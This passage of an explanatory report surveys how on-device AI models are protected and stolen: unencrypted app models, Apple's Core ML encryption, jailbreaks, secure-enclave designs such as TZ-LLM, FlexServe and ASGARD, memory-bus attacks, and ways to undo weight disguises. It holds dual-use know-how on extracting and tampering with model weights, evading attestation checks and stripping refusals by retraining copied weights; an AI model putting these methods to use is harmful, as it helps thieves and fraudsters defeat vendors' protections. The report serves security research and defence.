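The two studies are hard to compare directly because the earlier 41% is a share of apps and the later percentages are shares of models. Sun and colleagues also counted model files and found that 4,254 of 6,522 had no protection. That is 65%, though they report 77%. Measured by model files, the share of exposed models was lower in the newer collection. The two collections may cover different mixes of stores, so the fall may not reflect any change in developers' habits. Anyone who unpacked the Android apps could still get a large share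 of the models in them.

Decryption is fast, so speed is not a good reason to leave models unprotected. In the later study, a Pixel 6 phone decrypted a 1 MB model in 0.02 seconds. The researchers suspect that developers do so because most available tools work only with one vendor's products, or only with TensorFlow, which accounted for about 7% of the models they collected.

ModelXtractor was much less successful the second time. Only 27 distinct encrypted models were in formats it could handle, and the researchers obtained no complete, usable model from the ten they chose at random. Ruimin Sun co-wrote both studies, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the failure. Some obstacles were the same as before, such as apps that required foreign phone numbers or bank accounts. The tool also had trouble locating where a model began and ended in memory, and it doesn't recognise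 the ways newer software stores models. These results show that the tool was out of date and that extraction takes specialist effort for each format, but not that apps could run models without decrypting the weights.

*SoK*, another review, by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), describes a better tool called DeMistify, which identifies the parts of an app's own code that serve the model and reuses them along with it. The attacker then has less need to work out what input the model expects. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper about recovering models that developers have compiled into program code, reports that DeMistify got 82.73% of its models to run. But *NeuroDeX* still relies on the percentages that Sun and colleagues published years earlier for how often apps protect their models, so current practice in third-party apps is uncertain.

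*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (November 2026), the newest count, examines 1,137 files and bundles for Core ML, Apple's software for running models on its devices. In 368 of them, it found weights in plain form and detected no encryption. Many of the files carry labels from Apple's internal build system, so Apple evidently leaves some of its own models unencrypted. It may have little reason to encrypt them, since a model that predicts which widget a user wants has little value to a rival.

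Unencrypted model files are easier to tamper with as well as to copy. On a test device running iOS 26.1, changing 16 bytes in one model's weight file altered its prediction on seven of eight test inputs. Changing 64 bytes in a widget model reversed its answer on every test input. To do this on a victim's phone, an attacker would need write access to those files, which iOS normally denies.

### How Apple encrypts other developers' models

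Apple offers outside developers stronger protection than it gives these small models of its own. *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026) analyzes that protection. When a developer chooses to encrypt a model, Xcode, Apple's program for building apps, compiles it and encrypts it with 128-bit AES. Apple's servers hold the key, and the app contains only the encrypted model. When a user first opens the app, the phone requests the key from Apple in a message that identifies the key, the model and the developer's team. The phone then stores the key in a signed form.

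FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, manages the key and decrypts the model. Apple has heavily obfuscated FairPlay's code. The design avoids the weakness that Sun and colleagues found in Android apps that contain their own licences, because someone who copies an iPhone app gets nothing that will unlock the model. The key still reaches the phone, so the protection depends on how well FairPlay hides it there.

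FairPlay hid the key well enough that Pastuszak, a security consultant, could not recover it. He identified the cipher and worked out the layout of the encrypted file, including 80 bytes at the start that Apple leaves readable, but he could not decrypt the file without the key. He wondered whether changing the phone's request would make Apple's server return the key in raw form, but the code that creates the request was too obscure for him to try. The code that retrieves the stored key was also too obscure for him to follow.

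He then gave up on the key and used the app instead. With a debugger, a tool for pausing and inspecting a running program, he found where the app passes its input to Core ML. From there he could call the model directly with his own inputs. He calls the approach ugly, but it let him use another developer's encrypted model without decrypting the file.

Pastuszak's failure to recover the key does not prove that the weights are safe. His article describes no attempt to copy them from memory, the method Sun and colleagues used to get past encryption without keys. Nayan and colleagues compare Core ML's protection with Samsung's Knox, which decrypts a model into the device's memory when the app starts to use it. If Core ML does the same, the weights stay secret only if iOS prevents other software from reading that memory. Researchers have also decrypted the safety files that accompany Apple's own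 language models, as the section on filters describes.

### Keeping a file secret and restricting its use

Encrypting a model file hides the weights but does not control who can run the model or for what purpose, so people can still use it in place, as Pastuszak did.

The distinction matters because attackers want different things. A rival company needs the file to put the model in its own product. A fraudster trying to get a forged selfie past a bank's check mainly needs to know whether the model accepts each attempt, which a running copy of the bank's app will show. With enough of these answers, the fraudster can train an imitation model and use its gradients to improve the forgery. Huang and colleagues describe a similar attack that trained substitute models on inputs and answers collected from running Android apps. Images designed to fool the substitutes also fooled the originals.

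Hosting a model does not automatically restrict who can use it. *LM-Scout* (2025) examines 181 Android apps that use language models and finds that 127 lack proper measures to stop outsiders from using those models. It also reports automatically producing scripts that gave unrestricted access to the models in many of the apps. Strangers can therefore use a hosted model at the developer's expense even if its weights stay secret. However, the server's operator can add a check later without changing anything on users' phones.

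Researchers have put more effort into hiding models than into limiting what people can do with them. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers published between 2019 and 2025. About a quarter of the attack papers concerned model theft, compared with half of the defence papers. Adversarial attacks, which use altered inputs to fool a model, made up about a third of the attack papers, but none of the defence papers addressed them. These counts don't measure how often criminals use each kind of attack. Still, a company that bases its security priorities on this research may hide its face-checking model well but let anyone probe it through the app.

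### What a jailbreak changes

The restrictions that keep phone owners out of system files also stop one app from reading another's memory. Jailbreaking an iPhone removes these restrictions, usually by exploiting a flaw in the operating system. Rooting does the same on Android, and some manufacturers permit it. An owner who has done either can read the memory of any ordinary app, so encrypting the model file only delays them.

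The difficulty of gaining that control depends partly on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has power over everything else. According to *FlexServe* (2026), phone kernels are large and prone to bugs, and an attacker who takes over the kernel can steal both the weights and the user's data during inference. *TZ-LLM* (2025) adds that phone owners can gain access to a vendor's model by jailbreaking their phones. The weakness of software is real, but both papers propose hardware protection for language models, so their researchers have some interest in stressing it.

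A locked phone adds to the attacker's work mainly once, because everyone who installs an app gets the same model and the attacker needs to control only one phone. To gain that control, they have to find a jailbreak for the phone and its operating system version. Some apps refuse to run on a jailbroken phone, but the code that checks for this also runs on the phone the attacker controls. With a phone under their control, Sun and colleagues extracted a model in less than an hour when an app loaded it without asking for registration, though some loan apps could take several hours.

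The effort and money needed to jailbreak a phone vary widely. An old phone may have a well-known flaw and a free program that exploits it. For a current iPhone there may be no public method, so the attacker has to discover a new flaw or buy one. Attackers choose which phone to use, so if an app supports old phones, its model is exposed on the least secure of them. The developer can drop support for those phones but will lose some customers. Apple's largest on-device model runs only on its most capable devices, so an attacker can't use an old iPhone to extract it.

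An attacker may not need an iPhone. Huang and colleagues describe research in which attackers used the Android versions of iPhone apps to prepare attacks on the models in the iPhone versions. If a developer ships the same or a similar model on both systems, Apple's encryption protects only the iPhone copy. Personal computers are even easier to attack, since their owners don't need a jailbreak.

The lock is more useful against an intruder who wants something from a particular person's phone. Huang and colleagues note that attacks on a running model are practical on a device the attacker owns but much harder on someone else's. The intruder can't substitute an older phone and has to break into the victim's phone with whatever updates it has. The lock therefore protects the user's own prompts or a private adapter better than it protects a mass-market model. Users who jailbreak their own phones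 lose some of that protection, since malicious software may more easily read their prompts or change the weights.

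## Running a whole model inside a secure enclave

A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called a secure enclave, is memory and processor time that the hardware isolates even from the operating system's kernel. If a device decrypts a model's weights only there, jailbreaking the device no longer exposes them. Most phones already have a TEE, but phone makers set it up for small programs that protect keys, and a language model can be hundreds of times larger than the memory reserved for the TEE.

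### A large model in a small secure world

Most phones use Arm processors, whose enclave technology, TrustZone, divides the machine into two "worlds". The normal world runs Android, or another full operating system, and all the user's apps. The secure world runs a tiny operating system and a few trusted programs. Each processor core works in one world at a time. To switch, software executes a special instruction that hands control to the secure monitor, a small piece of highly privileged firmware, which starts the other world. One hardware controller blocks the normal world from reading or writing secure memory, and another blocks it from reading or writing the controls of devices that belong to the secure world, such as a fingerprint reader.

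The memory controller can protect only eight regions, and each must be one unbroken stretch of physical memory. Phone makers typically reserve 10 to 32 MB when the phone starts, according to *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a rival design. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, needs about 8 GB at eight bits per weight.

Permanently reserving 8 GB would leave too little memory for everything else on the phone. *FlexServe* measured a OnePlus 12 with 16 GB of memory and found 8.83 GB in use immediately after startup. On a 16 GB test board, reserving 8 GB for the secure world cut a database's throughput from about 1,546 to 883 transactions per second. Claiming the memory only when someone sends a prompt is slow, because the operating system has to move other programs' data to clear an unbroken block. Clearing an 8 GB block took 6.44 seconds on the board,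 compared with 0.56 seconds for 8 GB of scattered memory.

Phones also have a neural processor (NPU), a unit built to multiply large tables of numbers. Phone makers assign it to the normal world so that the camera and other apps can use it, which leaves the secure world with only the ordinary processor cores. On the board used for *TZ-LLM*, those cores took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, after 11.6 seconds of preparation, so the user would wait almost three minutes for the first word. The NPU read the prompt 12.5 times as fast.

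Giving the secure world its own copy of the driver, the software that operates the NPU, would also add risk and delay. The driver for the Rockchip NPU on that board has an estimated 60,000 lines of code, any of which might contain a flaw, and it would run alongside the programs that protect the phone's keys. Each handover between the two copies would take 32 milliseconds, because the driver has to restart.

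### How TZ-LLM makes room for the model

*TZ-LLM*, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, lets the secure memory grow and shrink. The weights are stored encrypted in flash, along with their key, which is encrypted under another key that the hardware protects. Only the secure world's operating system can unlock the model's key, and it releases that key only to the program that runs the model. The key is still on the device, but the main operating system's kernel can't read it.

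When a prompt arrives, the secure world requests memory next to the block it already holds. The normal operating system clears the space and loads the encrypted weights into it while the memory is still unprotected, which is safe because the kernel could already read the same encrypted file from flash. The secure world then closes that memory to the normal world and decrypts the weights in place. It checks that the new memory adjoins the old and uses checksums to confirm that the kernel has not supplied a forged file. After the model answers, the secure world wipes and returns memory starting from the far end, so whatever it still holds stays contiguous.

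These preparations would take several seconds if the user had to wait for all of them. But a language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so TZ-LLM can prepare later layers while the processors compute the current one. It clears memory for the later layers, reads their weights from flash and decrypts them, a technique the researchers call pipelined restoration.

For Llama-3-8B on the test board, overlapping the steps could cut the wait on a 512-token prompt from about 22 seconds to little more than 13. Clearing 8 GB of memory takes about 4 seconds, reading the weights from flash about 4, and decrypting them about 1. The NPU, at 12.5 times the speed of the ordinary cores, would need about 13 seconds to process the prompt. For a 32-token prompt, the calculation takes only about a second, so the user mostly waits for the flash storage.

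The wait can't be shorter than the longest of three totals: the time spent reading from flash, the time spent on work on the ordinary cores (including clearing memory and decrypting), and the time spent on calculation. TZ-LLM's scheduler came within about 10% of that limit in the tests. It runs the calculation as soon as it is ready, interrupting memory clearing or decryption if necessary. TZ-LLM can also keep the first few layers in secure memory between prompts, so that the next answer starts without waiting for flash.

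The NPU's driver is split between the normal and secure worlds. The full driver stays in the normal world, where it manages power and schedules jobs. The secure world has about 1,000 lines of driver code that can only start a job and collect the result. When the model needs the NPU, the secure side puts an empty "shadow job" in the normal driver's queue, alongside jobs from ordinary apps. When the shadow job's turn comes, the normal driver hands over the NPU. The secure driver cuts off the normal world's access to the NPU's controls, waits for any running job to finish, and only then lets the NPU read secure memory. Otherwise, a job left behind by a hostile kernel could copy out the weights. The kernel could also try to repeat old jobs or run jobs in the wrong order, so the secure driver checks each job against its own records. A hostile kernel can still stop the model from running, but that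 doesn't help anyone steal it.

### What the protection costs in speed

The researchers tested four open models at eight bits per weight, ranging from TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights, to Llama-3-8B. They ran the models on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a hobbyist board with a phone-class processor and 16 GB of memory, using prompts from sets of chats, chat summaries and phone-automation tasks. They compared *TZ-LLM* with two unprotected versions and with a naive port that uses no NPU and repeats all the preparation for each prompt.

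| Compared with | Wait for the first token | Speed of later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Naive port to TrustZone | 76.1% to 90.9% shorter | 0.9% to 23.2% faster |
| Unprotected model, weights read from flash for each prompt | 5.2% to 28.3% longer | 1.3% to 4.9% slower |
| Unprotected model, weights always in memory | 8.1% to 21.2% longer on long prompts, 2.5 to 3.7 times the overhead on short chats | 1.3% to 4.9% slower |

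The improvement over the naive port looks large because that port is so slow. Even the best reduction in the paper, 91.1%, would leave a wait of about 16 seconds for the 512-token prompt that took almost three minutes. The unprotected version that reads from flash is a fairer baseline, since a phone can't keep 8 GB of weights in memory all day. Compared with that version, the wait grew most for a 128-token prompt, by 22% to 55%. At that length, the calculation is too short to mask the time spent on clearing and decrypting, which compete with it for the same cores.

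The tests probably overstate the overhead in one respect, since the researchers filled the board's memory to make clearing it as slow as possible. But the results are also too favorable to the design, because TZ-LLM loads all the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, including those that a prompt doesn't use. It would therefore be a poor fit for Apple's largest on-device model.

*FlexServe*, a 2026 design from the same institute, does not need an unbroken stretch of memory. It uses a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system that controls which pages of physical memory the system can reach. The hypervisor can hide any page, wherever it lies, so it can gather 8 GB in 0.57 seconds. The ordinary operating system can still request the pages back when apps need them. On average, the first token arrived 2.44 times as fast as in a TrustZone version that already used pipelining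 and the NPU.

TZ-LLM had considered this method and rejected it because checking every page slowed ordinary apps by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst in its tests, and because the page checks alone don't stop other devices in the phone from reading memory directly. FlexServe answers the first objection by switching the checks off when no protected model is running, and the second by controlling the tables that govern those devices' access to memory. It also shows why chip makers' help matters. Rockchip's own NPU software is closed and couldn't accommodate the new design, so FlexServe relied on a community project that had reverse-engineered the chip.

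TZ-LLM is designed to keep the weights secret from an attacker who has taken over the normal operating system. FlexServe is designed to do that and also to stop the attacker from tampering with the model's computation. Neither can protect prompts that a user types into an ordinary app on a compromised phone, because the app runs under the normal operating system, so the protection mostly benefits the model's owner.

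### A virtual machine in place of the secure world

On a TrustZone phone, the phone maker decides what runs in the secure world. The device vendor signs FlexServe's model program, for example. A small firm that sells selfie checks to banks would have to persuade every phone maker to install its software. Moon and colleagues at Yonsei University instead put the model in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Android's kernel supports protected virtual machines through a feature called pKVM, in which a small trusted hypervisor hides each machine's memory from the main operating system.

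pKVM originally gave the main operating system control of every device. *ASGARD* extends it so that the hypervisor can lend the NPU to the protected virtual machine, block all other access, and reset the NPU before other software uses it. Because the protected virtual machine runs an ordinary Linux kernel, the chip maker's driver works without changes, as does the firmware in the secure world. This design increases the amount of code that must be free of flaws. *ASGARD* adds about 2,000 lines to the 12,000-line hypervisor, but cuts the virtual machine's software to 17.4 MB.

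With MobileNetV1, a small image-recognition model, *ASGARD* took 2.01% longer than an unprotected run. The delay comes mainly from operations the NPU cannot perform. Each time it passes work to the ordinary processor, the hardware leaves the protected machine and enters it again. Grouping these operations cut the number of exits for one object-detection model from 13 to 2 and reduced the overhead for a small text generator from 33.88% to 3.26%. These models are tiny, though, and each protected machine had only 512 MB of memory, so the results provide little evidence about an 8 GB language model. *FlexServe* objects to using a virtual machine for a model of that size because it needs extra memory for its own operating system and slows the phone even when no protected model is running.

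*ASGARD* also controls how the model reaches the phone. The protected machine starts only if the phone's startup software is locked and the model's provider has signed the machine's contents. It then proves its identity through attestation, a signed statement from the device about the code it is running. The provider sends the weights over an encrypted connection only after checking that signature. When the machine shuts down, it seals the weights with a secret that only the same enclave can use. An owner who unlocks the phone to install a modified system therefore shouldn't receive the model. *ASGARD* guarantees that the weights stay secret from any software in the normal world, provided that the hypervisor and the secure world are sound.

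### Checking which model a device runs

Attestation can also protect a phone maker against someone who swaps its model for another. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a reseller who replaces a device's original language model, perhaps with an unsafe one, leaving the maker to deal with the complaints.

Before the device ships, the maker adjusts the weights slightly so that each layer carries a hidden signature, which a secret key can reveal in the layer's output on certain stored inputs. The model runs in the normal world at nearly full speed. Every 100 tokens by default, a small protected virtual machine copies in a few randomly chosen layers and checks their signatures. If even one bit is wrong, it stops the model. The hypervisor watches for changes to the memory that holds the running model, so that nobody can show the genuine model to the checker while running another.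 The checks added about 8% to 9% to the time per token, and the signatures barely affected the quality of the models.

An attacker can sometimes evade the sampling. If a model has N layers, an attacker has altered t of them and each check examines k, the chance of passing one check is C(N − t, k) / C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b layers from a. In the researchers' example, an attacker alters 4 of a model's 36 layers and each check examines 4. The attacker has a 61% chance of passing a single check, but only about a 0.7% chance of passing all ten checks in a 1,000-token conversation. By the same formula, an attacker who alters one layer has about a 31% chance of passing all ten. These figures don't show whether altering one layer would be enough to change the model's behaviour in a way that is useful to the attacker.

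AttestLLM guarantees that a model is authentic but does not keep its weights secret. The weights are in the normal world, outside the enclave, in usable form, though the software shuffles their layout in memory. Zhang and colleagues also assume a trustworthy operating system, which a jailbroken phone does not have. A phone owner who wants a model that never refuses a request could copy the weights to a laptop and retrain them there, where no checker is running.

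### Attacks by someone who holds the device

All of these designs assume that the attacker works through software. TZ-LLM excludes physical attacks on memory because TrustZone does not encrypt it. An attacker could read the unencrypted weights by tapping the connection between the processor and the memory chips, or through a cold-boot attack, which reads the chips just after the power goes off, before their contents fade. FlexServe also excludes physical attacks.

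In slides for *ASGARD*, Moon and colleagues name "malicious device owners" as the people to guard against, but the paper excludes attackers who tamper with the hardware from its threat model, and the device owner is the person best placed to do that. The design does stop an owner who only roots the phone, and the paper suggests that chips with additional security hardware could support a stronger guarantee.

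The best recent evidence on physical attacks comes from servers. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on Intel's and AMD's enclaves. The attacker fits a small circuit board called an interposer between a memory module and its slot, and records all the data that passes through. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs under $1,000 and that the researchers extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes and also requires compromising the operating system's kernel. TEE.fail works on DDR5 memory, whereas Battering RAM and Wiretap, two attacks disclosed the month before, worked only on the older DDR4.

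Unlike TrustZone, the server chips encrypt their memory. But the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes, so an observer can spot repetitions and use them to infer secrets. Memory encryption alone would therefore not make a phone's enclave safe from its owner.

Intel and AMD both published advisories about the DDR5 attack, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. AMD's, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), announces no fix because AMD considers physical attacks out of scope for its enclave technology, SEV-SNP. Schneier on Security objects that physical access is exactly the threat secure enclaves are supposed to address. AMD is entitled to define what its product does, and a cloud company can limit physical access with guards and locked cages. A company that ships a model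 to phones can't limit access this way, because every customer has the hardware.

TEE.fail does not show that the same attack would work on a phone. Phone memory is usually soldered close to the processor, often directly on top of it, so there is no slot for an interposer and the attack would take much more skill. But, as with a jailbreak, an attacker needs to succeed only once to extract a mass-market model, so even a difficult and expensive attack could be worthwhile.

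A stolen attestation key would do even more damage to a design like *ASGARD*, because the provider sends the weights to anything that presents a valid signature. With the key from a single phone, an attacker could write a program that impersonates a genuine enclave, then receive and save the model. The provider could stop trusting that key once it learned of the theft, but by then the attacker would have the weights.

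Side-channel attacks infer secrets from traces of a calculation, such as its timing, without damaging the chip. The four designs leave these attacks out of scope, and their papers usually refer to separate defences. *TZ-LLM* acknowledges that its design adds two leaks, because the kernel can see how much memory each block of weights needs and how long each NPU job takes. These leaks could reveal a model's structure but not its weights. The researchers knew of no public report of an on-device language model's weights being stolen through a side channel, but this is weak reassurance because there are few protected models on phones to attack.

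Server enclaves have a worse record. A timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by watching encrypted memory, and CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack on the integrity of AMD's enclaves. It also lists a flaw Google reported in February 2025 that let an attacker load malicious microcode, the low-level instructions inside AMD's processors. Chip makers can often fix flaws like the microcode one with an update, but a phone's owner may decline to install it.

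### Whether any vendor does this

No large vendor appears to have announced that its phone or browser language model runs inside an enclave. Releases for desktop browsers and Windows suggest that the models there do not. Google delivers Gemini Nano to Chrome as a plain file, and Microsoft publishes the weights of Aion Instruct, so an enclave would not keep either model's weights secret.

For phones, the evidence comes mainly from researchers. *FlexServe* states that existing mobile devices always assign the NPU to the normal world, which would rule out a TrustZone-protected model that uses it. Moon and colleagues wrote in 2025 that TrustZone-based methods of protecting models had not been adopted in practice. Both groups were proposing replacements for existing methods, and their general remarks about phones are weaker evidence than a document from Apple, Google or Samsung about a particular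 phone would be.

Large companies sell enclaves for AI in their data centres. Unmitigated Risk dates the cloud providers' push to 2024 and says Google announced protected clusters with Nvidia's AI chips in May 2025. A customer who rents a server pays extra to keep data from the company that runs it, whereas a phone buyer gains almost nothing from a feature that hides the phone maker's model and makes answers slower. The firms with the most to protect, such as sellers of identity checks, generally don't control the phones.

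### Using the model through the enclave's front door

Even an unbreakable enclave would have to accept prompts and return answers. In *TZ-LLM*, an ordinary app in the normal world sends the request, and the owner of a rooted phone controls that app. The owner could replace it with a script that submits prompts all day without seeing the model's weights. This is in-place use, as with the developer who called another firm's encrypted Core ML model through a debugger.

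An enclave would therefore not stop the fraudster who tests forged selfies against a bank's face check. *ASGARD* makes this a little harder by returning only the final label, not the confidence scores that would show the fraudster whether each change to a picture was helping. An enclave can withhold less of a language model's output, because the user asked for the text itself.

The enclave also sends the vendor no record of these prompts. The vendor can use attestation to verify that the genuine model is running on a genuine phone, but attestation would still succeed if the owner used the model for something the vendor forbids.

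## Splitting a model between an enclave and the main processor

TZ-LLM and competing systems protect a whole model, but they require changes to how the phone allocates its memory and neural processor, which a small firm can't make. Partitioning is a lighter alternative that keeps a small part of the model in the enclave and runs the rest at full speed on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) or neural processor, where the device's owner can read it.

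*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 66% of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying data by weights. Another 25% is attention, in which the model multiplies values computed from the prompt by one another. Even a slow enclave can handle the rest, which is less than 8%, but the weights that a thief wants are used in the 66%. A designer therefore has to either choose a few weights to hide or disguise the weights before they leave the enclave.

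### Five ways to divide a model

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, reviewed designs published since 2018 and sorted ten of them into five groups. A neural network passes data through a series of layers. Some designs keep the deep layers, near the output, in the enclave, while others keep the shallow layers, near the input, or a random selection from the middle. One design hides the weights with the largest absolute values, whichever layer they are in. The last group hides only the non-linear layers, which are simple steps between the multiplications, such as replacing every negative number with zero. These designs send the other layers to the GPU with their weights disguised.

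All ten designs aim to limit the device's owner to the strictest black-box access, in which the model returns an answer such as "genuine face" but not its confidence. This is realistic for narrow models, since all 24 popular Android apps the researchers checked returned only the answer. Designers had generally assumed that an attacker would learn little more from the exposed layers than from the answers. Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption against an attacker who can also download material from the internet.

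### Filling in the hidden layers

Companies often start from a public image model, pretrained on a large general collection, and continue training it on their own data. An attacker can find the same public model. The attacker first works out the structure of the company's model from the exposed layers and the answers, then takes a public model with that structure and overwrites its layers with the exposed ones. Only the hidden layers still have the public model's values, which are probably close to the right ones. Finally, the attacker sends images to the model on the device, records its answers and trains the copy on them, using less than 1% as many images as the company's training set contains.

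The researchers compared this attack with two baselines. In the white-box baseline, nothing is in the enclave, so the attacker takes the model. In the black-box baseline, the whole model is in the enclave, so the attacker has the public model and the same small number of answers but no exposed weights. The main experiments covered three image networks (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16) and four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and the face dataset UTKFace). The table gives the accuracy of the stolen copy for one of these twelve combinations, and the average over all twelve as a multiple of the black-box result.

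| What the enclave holds | Design tested | Stolen accuracy, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | Average multiple of black-box accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box baseline) | None | 95.9% | 4.28 |
| Last layer | DarkneTZ | 87.6% | 3.92 |
| First four layers | Serdab | 93.9% | 4.03 |
| Largest 1% of weights, and the non-linear layers | Magnitude | 89.9% | 3.91 |
| Random 20% of layers | SOTER | 92.6% | 3.76 |
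| Non-linear layers, with the other weights disguised | ShadowNet | 91.6% | 4.28 |
| Everything (black-box baseline) | None | 19.9% | 1.00 |

Every design failed. ShadowNet, the only one that relied mainly on disguising the weights, was on average no better than no protection, and the researchers recovered 95% of its disguised weights. But the multiples of black-box accuracy depend heavily on how badly the black-box attacker does. With VGG16, an attacker with access to an unprotected model reached about 6.7 times the black-box accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, but only twice on UTKFace, where the black-box attacker already reached 45%.

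The researchers also tried membership inference, working out whether a particular picture was in the training data. This matters when the pictures are customers' faces. The attack was right about 58% to 70% of the time against the five designs and about 70% of the time against an unprotected model, compared with 50% for guessing. SOTER resisted the attack best, but it also puts the most layers in the enclave.

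### Searching for a split that is safe and cheap

The obvious response is to move more of the model into the enclave. For each design, Zhang and colleagues looked for the setting that needs the least computing inside the enclave while keeping the stolen model's accuracy within a chosen margin of the black-box result. They varied how many layers or weights each design hid and repeated the attacks. They left out ShadowNet, which has no such setting.

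To stop model stealing, the enclave had to do most of the model's arithmetic. Its average share was 82% for designs that hide deep layers, 91% for those that hide large weights, and about 95% for those that hide shallow or intermediate layers. The researchers assume an enclave is about 30 times slower than a GPU. A model with 82% of its arithmetic in the enclave would then take about 25 times as long as on the GPU alone (0.82 × 30 + 0.18), which saves little time compared with running the whole model in the enclave.

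The right setting was also hard to predict. When the deep layers of AlexNet were hidden, running 39% of the arithmetic in the enclave was enough for STL-10 and UTKFace, but CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 required the whole network. A company would have to attack its own model at every setting to find the right one, and do so again for the next model. Membership inference was easier to stop. With deep layers hidden, 17% of the arithmetic was enough on average, so a company that cares more about its training data than its weights can run less of the model in the enclave.

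### Partition before training

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to companies training all of a public model on private data before deciding what to hide. By then the private data has changed every layer, so any part kept outside the enclave contains some information from it. Their own design, TEESlice, settles what to hide before training. The company freezes the public model, called the backbone, and adds small pieces, called slices, that carry data between nearby layers. Training on private data changes only the slices. The enclave holds the slices and the non-linear layers, and the GPU runs the rest of the backbone, which is already public.

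The slices have to be small. TEESlice starts with many of them, each 18 times smaller than the layer it feeds, and gives each an importance score. Training adjusts these scores along with the slices. TEESlice then repeatedly removes the least important slices and retrains the others, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's.

The data that passes between the enclave and the GPU also needs protection, because an attacker who saw both the input and the output of a slice could work out what it does. The enclave therefore adds a random number, called a one-time pad, to each value it sends out. Suppose the GPU multiplies by a weight of 3 and the secret value is 5. With a pad of 40, the enclave sends 45, gets back 135 and subtracts 3 × 40 = 120, leaving 15, which is 3 × 5. The real system uses remainders after division by a large prime, which also hides the size of the secret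 value. This method works only for multiplication and addition, so the non-linear layers stay in the enclave. The enclave can also check the GPU's results with little computation by comparing a random combination of them with a figure computed in advance.

Someone has to calculate the 120 beforehand, and that takes as much arithmetic as the GPU saves. Zhang and colleagues have the vendor or the enclave do it in an offline phase, so it doesn't delay the answer. This is fine for a photo check that runs twice a day. A language model would need fresh pads for every layer and every token, and a phone would have to prepare them while idle. Cutting down on this work is risky, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) examines partitions that rely on precomputation.

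TEESlice put an average of 5% of the arithmetic in the enclave. Copies stolen from it averaged 1.23 times the black-box accuracy, compared with 3.76 times for the best earlier design. In the example from the table, the stolen copy reached 31.4% accuracy, well above the black-box 19.9% but too low for a useful copy. When the attacker could ask for up to 30,000 answers, the results against TEESlice and against a fully enclosed model did not differ significantly.

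The researchers report no loss of accuracy, and the average loss was only 0.34%, excluding AlexNet. AlexNet generally improved because its replacement had a larger backbone. But ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.9% to 76.8%, a drop some companies would mind.

Speed was more uneven than the 5% figure suggests. On a desktop PC with an Intel enclave and an older Nvidia graphics card, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images a second, which is enough for live video and on average 18 times as fast as the enclave alone. Running the model on the GPU without protection was 1.4 times as fast as TEESlice for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, but 11 times as fast for AlexNet. GPU computation took only 3% of TEESlice's running time, moving data in and out of the enclave took 36%, and computation inside the enclave took most of the rest.

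The design assumes that the enclave has no side-channel leaks and that the company is willing to train its model this way from the start. It also assumes that the backbone is worthless to a thief, which is true only if the backbone is public.

### Disguising the weights instead

Many companies have already trained their models in the ordinary way, so researchers have kept working on ways to disguise those models' weights. In a language model, each column of a table of weights turns the incoming data into one output number. If the enclave shuffles the columns before giving them to the GPU, the outputs come back in the shuffled order. If it multiplies a column by 3, the corresponding output triples. The enclave keeps the order and the multipliers secret and can use them to undo both changes.

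This takes the enclave very little computation. For a table of 768 columns with 768 weights each, the GPU does 589,824 multiplications per token, while the enclave does 768 divisions and some rearranging. TransLinkGuard only shuffles, SOTER only rescales, and ShadowNet does both and adds a mask. Other designs add secret numbers, or masks, to the weights. Removing a fully random mask would take the enclave as many multiplications as running the layer, so designers use masks with a simple structure. NNSplitter changes only a small fraction of the weights. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) changes all of them with a low-rank mask, the product of two thin tables, as in a LoRA adapter.

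A column of weights has a direction and a length, like an arrow. Shuffling the columns changes their order and rescaling them changes their lengths, but neither changes their directions. Fine-tuning a public model on private data barely changes the directions either. Wang and colleagues measured this with cosine distance, which is 0 for columns that point the same way and 1 for columns at right angles. On average, a fine-tuned column was 0.0006 from its own public original, 0.80 from the next closest public column and 0.995 from a random one. An attacker can therefore identify each disguised column by finding the public column with the closest direction.

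### A worked example with three columns

Suppose a public model has three columns of three weights: P1 = (4, 3, 0), P2 = (0, 3, 4) and P3 = (4, 0, −3). A company fine-tunes it and gets (4.1, 2.9, 0.1), (0.1, 3.2, 3.9) and (3.9, 0.2, −3.1). The enclave shuffles these private columns and multiplies them by 2, 0.5 and 3 in their new order, so the attacker sees:

- A = (0.2, 6.4, 7.8)
- B = (1.95, 0.1, −1.55)
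- C = (12.3, 8.7, 0.3)

None of them looks much like a public column. The cosine similarity of two columns a and b is (a · b) / (|a| |b|), where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and the length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's entries. It equals 1 minus the cosine distance. For A and P2, a · b is 0.2 × 0 + 6.4 × 3 + 7.8 × 4 = 50.4. The lengths are 10.09 and 5, so the similarity is 50.4 / 50.46 = 0.999. The same calculation applies to the other pairs.

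| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.396 | **0.999** | −0.448 |
| B | 0.650 | −0.473 | **0.999** |
| C | **0.999** | 0.362 | 0.641 |

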